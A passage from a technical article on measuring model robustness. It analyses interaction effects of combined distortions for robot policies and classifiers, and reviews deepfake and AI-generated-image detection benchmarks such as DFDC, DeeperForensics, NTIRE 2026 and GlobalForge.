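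$$S_{\text{together}} - S_{\text{each}} = R_c - R_e$$

where $S_{\text{together}}$ is the success rate under all the changes at once and $S_{\text{each}}$ is the share of cases that succeed under every change alone. When the two kinds are equally common, the difference is zero however many cases have changed.

Emergent failures and compensated successes nearly cancelled out for a program called OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity level. They occurred in 13.50% and 13.75% of cases, so the net difference was 0.25 points even though more than a quarter of outcomes had changed. The largest such case was UniVLA at the mildest level, where 29.0% of outcomes changed but the net difference of −4 points was statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 2.25).

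The changes did not always cancel out, and the net difference was distinguishable from zero in 10 of the 18 combinations of program and severity. A program called VLA-JEPA had the most changed outcomes, 34.5%, and its emergent failures outnumbered its compensated successes by 11 points. At the mildest level, it failed in 13% of cases with all the changes combined. Three quarters of those failures were emergent, so someone who had studied only the single-change runs would not have expected them.

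Some of these changes could be due to chance. Three of the six programs, including VLA-JEPA, choose their movements partly at random, so they may fail a case on one attempt and succeed on the next even if nothing has changed. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the whole test for these three, the rates of emergent failure and compensated success changed by less than 3 points. But random failures would also occur at a similar rate each time, so stable rates don't rule out chance. It would be better to check whether the same cases changed outcome in both runs. The results for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA don't have this problem, because neither program chooses its movements at random.

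The method also loses power near the extremes. A program called PredVLA failed so often when the instruction was reworded that it succeeded in about 1% of cases or fewer under all six changes. Combining the changes could therefore turn very few successes into failures, so the program's low rate of changed outcomes does not show that the changes act independently. The only combination Sawada and Kasahara tested was all six changes together, so their results can't show which pair or trio caused an emergent failure.

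### Matched outcomes for a classifier

To use the method on an image classifier, a tester records whether each image is classified correctly under blur alone, under JPEG compression alone, and under both. These invented results cover 1,000 images:

| | Right under both together | Wrong under both together |
|---|---|---|
| Right under each alone | 790 | 60 |
| Wrong under at least one alone | 50 | 100 |

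Suppose the accuracy is 95% on clean images, 91% under blur and 90% under compression. The additive rule predicts 86% for the two together, and the actual accuracy is 84%. The interaction is only 2 points, but 60 images that were classified correctly under each distortion alone are misclassified under both, and 50 that were misclassified under at least one are now classified correctly. A tester who looked only at averages would miss these changes and probably conclude that the single-factor results were good enough.

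By looking at the 60 emergent failures one by one, the developer may find that most of them come from the same image generator or show small faces, a weakness that neither single-factor test revealed. An image that fails under noise alone but succeeds under noise and blur is a compensated success, and it suggests that the classifier is reacting to the noise itself, which the blur partly removes.

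For detectors, the tester should count real and fake items separately, because balanced accuracy may not show that the threshold no longer fits. If two distortions together lower every score more than either does alone, some fakes drop below the threshold and become emergent failures. Some real images that the detector had wrongly flagged under one distortion also drop below it and become compensated successes. The balanced accuracy may hardly change, even though the detector now misses more fakes and raises fewer false alarms.

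A classifier is easier to test this way than a robot because its answers normally don't vary between runs. If a distortion is random, though, the tester should reuse the noise from the single-factor test, just as Sawada and Kasahara reused the settings of each separate change. Otherwise the outcome for an image may change because the noise is different rather than because the distortions were combined.

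The method needs right and wrong answers, so it doesn't apply directly to AUC. A tester who cares about ranking can use the scores themselves. If *s* is the detector's score for one image, then

$$s_{AB} - s_A - s_B + s_{\text{clean}}$$

measures how far the score under both distortions departs from what the separate changes predict for that image. Large values for many fakes and few real images, or the reverse, would mean that the combination affects the ranking. Most of these scores come free with an ordinary single-factor test, provided that the tester saves the result for each image and not just the average. Each combination then needs only one more copy of the test set.

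## Tests on randomly mixed data and on images from the internet

Testing each important chain of operations on its own copy of the test set takes many runs, and the tester has to decide in advance which ones are important. Some researchers therefore aim for realism instead of isolating operations. They either apply random distortions to a test set and score it as a whole, or collect images that platforms and cameras have already altered.

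### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge was a public competition with prize money and 2,114 teams. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes its final test set of 10,000 ten-second clips, half of them fake. Half of the clips came from footage of paid actors filmed for the project, and the other half from the internet.

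The organisers left the training clips unaltered but altered about 79% of the test clips. Roughly 70% of all test clips received ordinary processing at a random strength, such as blur, noise, re-encoding, lower resolution or a different frame rate. Roughly 30% received a "distractor", such as moving text, pasted-in faces, or a dog mask like those in social media apps. If the organisers chose the two independently, 21% of test clips would have received neither (0.3 × 0.7), which matches the 79% altered, and another 21% would have received both.

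Each entrant gave every clip a probability *p* of being fake, and the organisers ranked the entrants by log loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real clip. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.693. Log loss punishes confident mistakes heavily. A fake rated 90% likely to be fake adds 0.11 to the sum, while a fake rated 1% likely adds 4.6.

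These are the log losses of the five winners:

| Team | All clips | Actor clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NTechLab | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

Lu and Ebrahimi object that the overall scores hardly separate the winners, and that removing a few fakes or blurring the clips slightly more could change the order. The gap of 0.0005 between first and second place supports their objection. It amounts to 5 units of loss over 10,000 clips, and rating a single fake 0.7% likely to be fake adds that much loss.

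The five detectors' overall scores span 0.009, but their scores on each half span more than 0.04. NTechLab scored best on the actor clips and worst on the internet clips, and these differences largely cancelled out in its overall score.

The five teams are in the table because their totals were nearly equal, so a team that did better on one half almost had to do worse on the other. Their results are therefore not evidence that doing well on the actor clips made a detector worse on the internet clips. Across all submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that detectors that did well on the actor clips also tended to do well on the internet clips. Many of those submissions were no better than guessing on either half, which contributes to this correlation.

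On the internet clips, four of the winners had a log loss only slightly better than 0.693, the score for always predicting a probability of 50%, and NTechLab did worse. Yet the best models in the competition reached an AUC of 73.4% on these clips, well above chance. Overconfidence probably explains much of the poor log loss.

Organisers who record what they did to each clip can still break down the results afterwards. Dolhansky and colleagues did this, excluding clips that had both ordinary processing and a distractor. Noise and pasted-in faces were among the hardest alterations. Blur, rotation and horizontal flips were among the easiest, probably because developers often train on them. The hardest distractor was a flower crown, which covers only part of the forehead. The dog mask, which covers the nose and mouth, was one of the easier ones.

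However, the dog mask was hard for a later detector. *FakeOut* (2022) reports 215 dog-mask clips in the test set, many of them labelled real, and a higher AUC once these clips are removed. *FakeOut* argues for leaving them out because the mask is such an aggressive edit. That may be reasonable, but a score without them isn't comparable with one that includes them. A single-factor test would list the dog mask in its own row, so readers could decide whether it matters.

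### DeeperForensics-1.0

For *DeeperForensics-1.0*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020) made 1,000 fake videos by swapping the faces of 100 paid actors into YouTube footage, then produced 9,000 distorted versions. They used seven distortions, including blur, noise, compression and colour changes, at five strengths. Of the distorted videos, 6,000 have one distortion and 3,000 have a mixture.

They trained five detectors on undistorted videos and tested them on three versions of the test set. These are the accuracies in percent:

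| Detector | Undistorted | Random distortion, strongest level | Random distortion, random level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 98.50 | 87.63 | 92.38 |
| TSN | 99.25 | 91.50 | 95.00 |
| I3D | 100.00 | 90.75 | 96.88 |
| ResNet+LSTM | 100.00 | 90.63 | 97.13 |
| XceptionNet | 100.00 | 88.38 | 94.75 |

The paper describes distortions only for the fake videos. If the real half of the test set stayed clean, each detector gave the same answers on it as before, and every new mistake was a missed fake. I3D's loss of 9.25 points would then mean it missed 18.5% of the fakes.

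Training on distorted fakes brought accuracy on the distorted test sets back to between 94% and 100%. But if only the fakes were distorted, a detector could reach that accuracy by learning to label any blurry or noisy video as fake, including authentic ones.

Jiang and colleagues also made a hidden test set of 400 videos. *DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 on Real-World Face Forgery Detection* (2021) describes a competition scored on this set. They collected fakes made by several undisclosed methods, distorted every video more than once, and kept only those that fooled at least 50 of 100 viewers. The five detectors trained on undistorted videos scored between 74.75% and 79.25%. Adding fakes with mixed distortions to the training set raised those scores by only 0.9 to 4.1 points.

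The hidden set has no undistorted version, so nobody can tell how much of the difficulty comes from the distortions, the unfamiliar methods or the selection of convincing fakes. Dolhansky and colleagues add that it is unclear how many of the 400 videos are real, which makes the accuracy hard to interpret.

Lu and Ebrahimi write that only a small portion of the test data in both datasets was distorted, at a single severity level. The datasets' own papers contradict this. In one dataset, 79% of the clips were altered at random levels, and in the other, the whole hidden set was distorted. The objection that one can't identify a detector's weaknesses from a single overall score still holds.

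### NTIRE 2026

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for detectors of AI-generated images and reports results on altered and unaltered images separately. The competition used 108,750 real images and 185,750 images from 42 generators, with 36 types of transformation in total across its stages. It had 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions.

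The organisers transformed half of the test images in each class. They applied one to five operations in a row to each of these images, drawing the operations at random from different groups, such as noise, blur and compression, and setting the strength of each at random. The operations also include neural compression, invisible watermarks and attacks meant to erase watermarks. The organisers matched the generated images to the real ones in resolution and JPEG quality, which makes it harder for a classifier to tell them apart by file format, a shortcut that many older collections allow.

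Participants received 12 transformations for training. The two final test sets had 22 and 24, including some that were not in the training list.

These are the AUC scores in percent for the top nine teams, averaged over the two final test sets:

| Team | Untransformed | Transformed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | 99.74 | 97.23 | 2.51 |
| Ant International | 99.72 | 97.21 | 2.51 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 97.86 | 92.51 | 5.35 |
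| INTSIG | 98.53 | 91.30 | 7.23 |
| vincentlc | 95.27 | 87.30 | 7.97 |
| UESTC | 97.29 | 86.79 | 10.50 |
| Reagvis Labs | 94.52 | 86.03 | 8.49 |
| PSU | 92.27 | 84.08 | 8.19 |
| Shallow Real | 99.53 | 83.36 | 16.17 |

INTSIG's untransformed score is recalculated here from its two test sets, because the published average of 98.97 is higher than both of them.

The organisers ranked teams only by their results on the transformed images. The team Shallow Real was within a quarter of a point of the winner on untransformed images but finished ninth. If the organisers had scored all the images together, the team's results on untransformed images would have partly hidden its weakness on transformed ones.

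MICV took first place by 0.02 points overall, while Ant International was ahead on the hidden test set. With about 625 transformed images per class in each set, the standard error of an AUC near 97% is roughly half a point. Comparing two detectors on the same images is more precise, but probably not precise enough to show that a 0.02-point difference is real.

The gap compares different images, unlike the drops in a single-factor test, so it includes chance differences in difficulty. The published results also are not broken down by operation.

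The scores also don't show which design choices made the winners robust. MICV combined six large networks and trained them on millions of images, with distortions of increasing difficulty. Ant International trained on about a million images with up to six distortions each. TeleAI-TeleGuard inspected the validation images and added three distortions that resembled them. The winning scores are therefore evidence of what a well-prepared team can achieve under these rules, and a published detector without this preparation may do much worse.

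### The case for mixing

A platform choosing between two detectors needs to know which will make fewer mistakes on its uploads. It can tell directly from their overall scores if the test set contains the same distortions as the uploads, in the same combinations and proportions. With a table of performance drops for each distortion separately, someone still has to weight the rows and guess how the distortions combine. A hidden random mixture also makes it harder for competitors to tune a detector to a few known conditions.

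This argument depends on the proportions being right, and the competition organisers chose theirs for other reasons. The NTIRE organisers ran their own detectors on distorted images to find the most challenging operations, which makes the contest demanding but does not produce a sample of ordinary uploads. Dolhansky and colleagues do not derive their 70% and 30% from measured traffic either.

The share of fakes also differs from normal use. Dolhansky and colleagues point out that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake, while half of their test clips were. They propose correcting the precision, which is the share of flagged videos that really are fake:

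$$wP = \frac{TP}{TP + \alpha\,FP}$$

where *TP* is the number of fakes caught, *FP* is the number of real videos wrongly flagged, and α is how many times more real videos there are per fake in actual traffic than in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the fakes and flags 1% of the real videos. On a balanced test set its precision is 0.90 / 0.91, or 99%. With α = 100, it falls to 0.90 / 1.90, or 47%. A distortion that raised the false alarms from 1% to 3% would lower the balanced accuracy by only one point, but the weighted precision would fall to 23%.

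### Natural shifts and effective robustness

Another way to test classifiers on realistic data is to use photographs that nobody has altered for the test. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether classifiers that withstand artificial distortions also do better on such photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including the ImageNet-C corruptions.

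Their natural test sets include ImageNetV2, a new set of images modeled on the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. Some of the other sets consist of video frames, and others of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

As with ImageNet-C, a high score may only reflect a model's general accuracy, so Taori and colleagues first work out what score to expect. Using 78 models trained in the standard way, they fit a line that predicts accuracy on the new test set from accuracy *x* on the standard one:

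$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = m\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + c$$

The logarithms straighten a relationship that would otherwise bend near 0% and 100%. The effective robustness of a model *f* is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is its accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new one. If models with 76% on the standard set typically get 64% on the new one, a model that goes from 76% to 67% has an effective robustness of 3 points. Unlike the relative corruption error of ImageNet-C, this measure allows for how large a drop is normal for a model of that accuracy.

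A second measure, relative robustness, is the change in accuracy on the new test set when a developer adds a robustness technique to a model. It is needed because a technique can raise effective robustness (ρ) while making the model worse on both test sets. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. Among ResNet-50 models, however, their relative robustness on those frames averaged −8.5 points, so the ordinary models performed better on average.

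Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (an r² of 1.00, where 1 means all points lie on the line). For ObjectNet, the r² was 0.95. Few models were far above the line. Among the more accurate ones, the main exceptions had much more training data, and even their gains were small. One trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. Extra data didn't always help, since a model trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

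Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to artificial distortions often carries over little or not at all to the natural test sets, and that existing measures of it predict robustness on those sets weakly at best. These results are a strong reason not to treat a good ImageNet-C score as a sign of general reliability. The models they tested date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

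Later work by Laugros and colleagues is more encouraging, since their benchmarks of varied distortions predicted losses on ObjectNet fairly well. Both results can hold if the choice of distortions matters.

Neither result settles the question for uploaded images. ObjectNet is difficult because of what its photographs show, and a classifier that fails on an overturned chair may still handle compression without trouble. When a platform shrinks and compresses pictures, the changes are much closer to those in a single-factor test.

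### Images that platforms have already processed

Several collections of real and AI-generated images are meant to capture that processing directly. *GlobalForge* tests detectors on eight groups of such "in-the-wild" images without adding any distortion. BFree-Online contains images taken directly from social media, and real-chain contains images that had already been processed several times on social platforms. Li, Wang and colleagues introduced RR-Dataset in 2025 to bring evaluation closer to real-world conditions.

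GlobalForge also scores the same 12 existing detectors on its artificial benchmark, RealDeg-Bench, so the rankings can be compared. The figures are balanced accuracies in percent, and the second column is the published average over clean and distorted images:

| Detector | RealDeg-Bench, clean | RealDeg-Bench, average | RR-Dataset | BFree-Online | real-chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPL | 86.31 | 82.13 | 78.12 | 68.40 | 63.45 |
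| B-Free | 84.44 | 80.90 | 69.50 | 87.10 | 57.91 |
| DDA | 84.77 | 80.30 | 70.30 | 81.20 | 65.81 |
| DRCT | 74.79 | 71.15 | 58.20 | 77.10 | 64.43 |
| AIDE | 63.79 | 59.69 | 56.91 | 67.35 | 45.09 |
| FatFormer | 57.93 | 55.53 | 50.44 | 54.16 | 53.45 |
| NPR | 54.05 | 54.38 | 57.24 | 55.95 | 45.55 |
| C2P-CLIP | 52.89 | 53.17 | 50.00 | 32.70 | 51.30 |
| Effort | 50.70 | 51.45 | 52.61 | 59.30 | 65.36 |
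| SAFE | 49.62 | 49.98 | 56.76 | 55.19 | 63.09 |
| UnivFD | 50.15 | 48.54 | 49.41 | 69.68 | 62.27 |
| Aligned | 47.46 | 47.90 | 47.70 | 38.10 | 49.13 |

B-Free is second on RealDeg-Bench but seventh on real-chain. Effort is near chance on RealDeg-Bench and second on real-chain.

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlations calculated from this table between the RealDeg-Bench average and the other test sets are 0.90 for RR-Dataset, 0.62 for BFree-Online and only 0.26 for real-chain. The last figure is very uncertain because it is based on 12 detectors, and a rough 95% interval is −0.4 to 0.7.

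Effort, SAFE and UnivFD are near chance on RealDeg-Bench even without distortion, so their low rank there isn't evidence of how they respond to compression or blur. They do better on real-chain, perhaps because they recognise the generators behind its fakes or because its real photographs are of a different kind. Effort's scores therefore don't support the conclusion that artificial distortions are misleading.

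Effort's second place also depends on how it was trained. The GlobalForge researchers retrained six of the 12 detectors, including Effort, on a common dataset and used the published versions of the others. The published version of Effort scores 46.18% on real-chain. If all 12 were published versions, Effort would be ninth on real-chain and B-Free would be fourth, behind DDA, DRCT and GAPL. Those four also lead on RealDeg-Bench, although the paper has no RealDeg-Bench scores for the published versions of the six retrained detectors.

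Small differences in score can also move a detector several places in the ranking. The top six detectors on real-chain are within 3.6 points of each other. On RealDeg-Bench, eight of the 12 detectors average below 60%, and much of their order may be due to chance. B-Free may rank first on BFree-Online partly because the same research team made both.

The missing piece is a score on the internet images as they were before anyone uploaded them. With it, the difference between a laboratory collection and an internet collection would split in two:

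$$M_{\text{lab}} - M_{\text{internet}} = \left(M_{\text{lab}} - M_{\text{before}}\right) + \left(M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{internet}}\right)$$

The first bracket reflects the different generators and photographs, and only the second reflects the platform's processing. Researchers who download images from social media rarely have the originals, so they can't separate the two effects.

A tester can get around this by uploading a test set to the platform and downloading it again. The tester can then treat the platform as a single condition and compare each detector's results on the downloaded copies with its results on the clean originals. Shrinking and compressing the same originals in the laboratory would show how closely the simulation matches the platform's effect on each detector. Testers would need to repeat the comparison from time to time because platforms change their compression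 settings.
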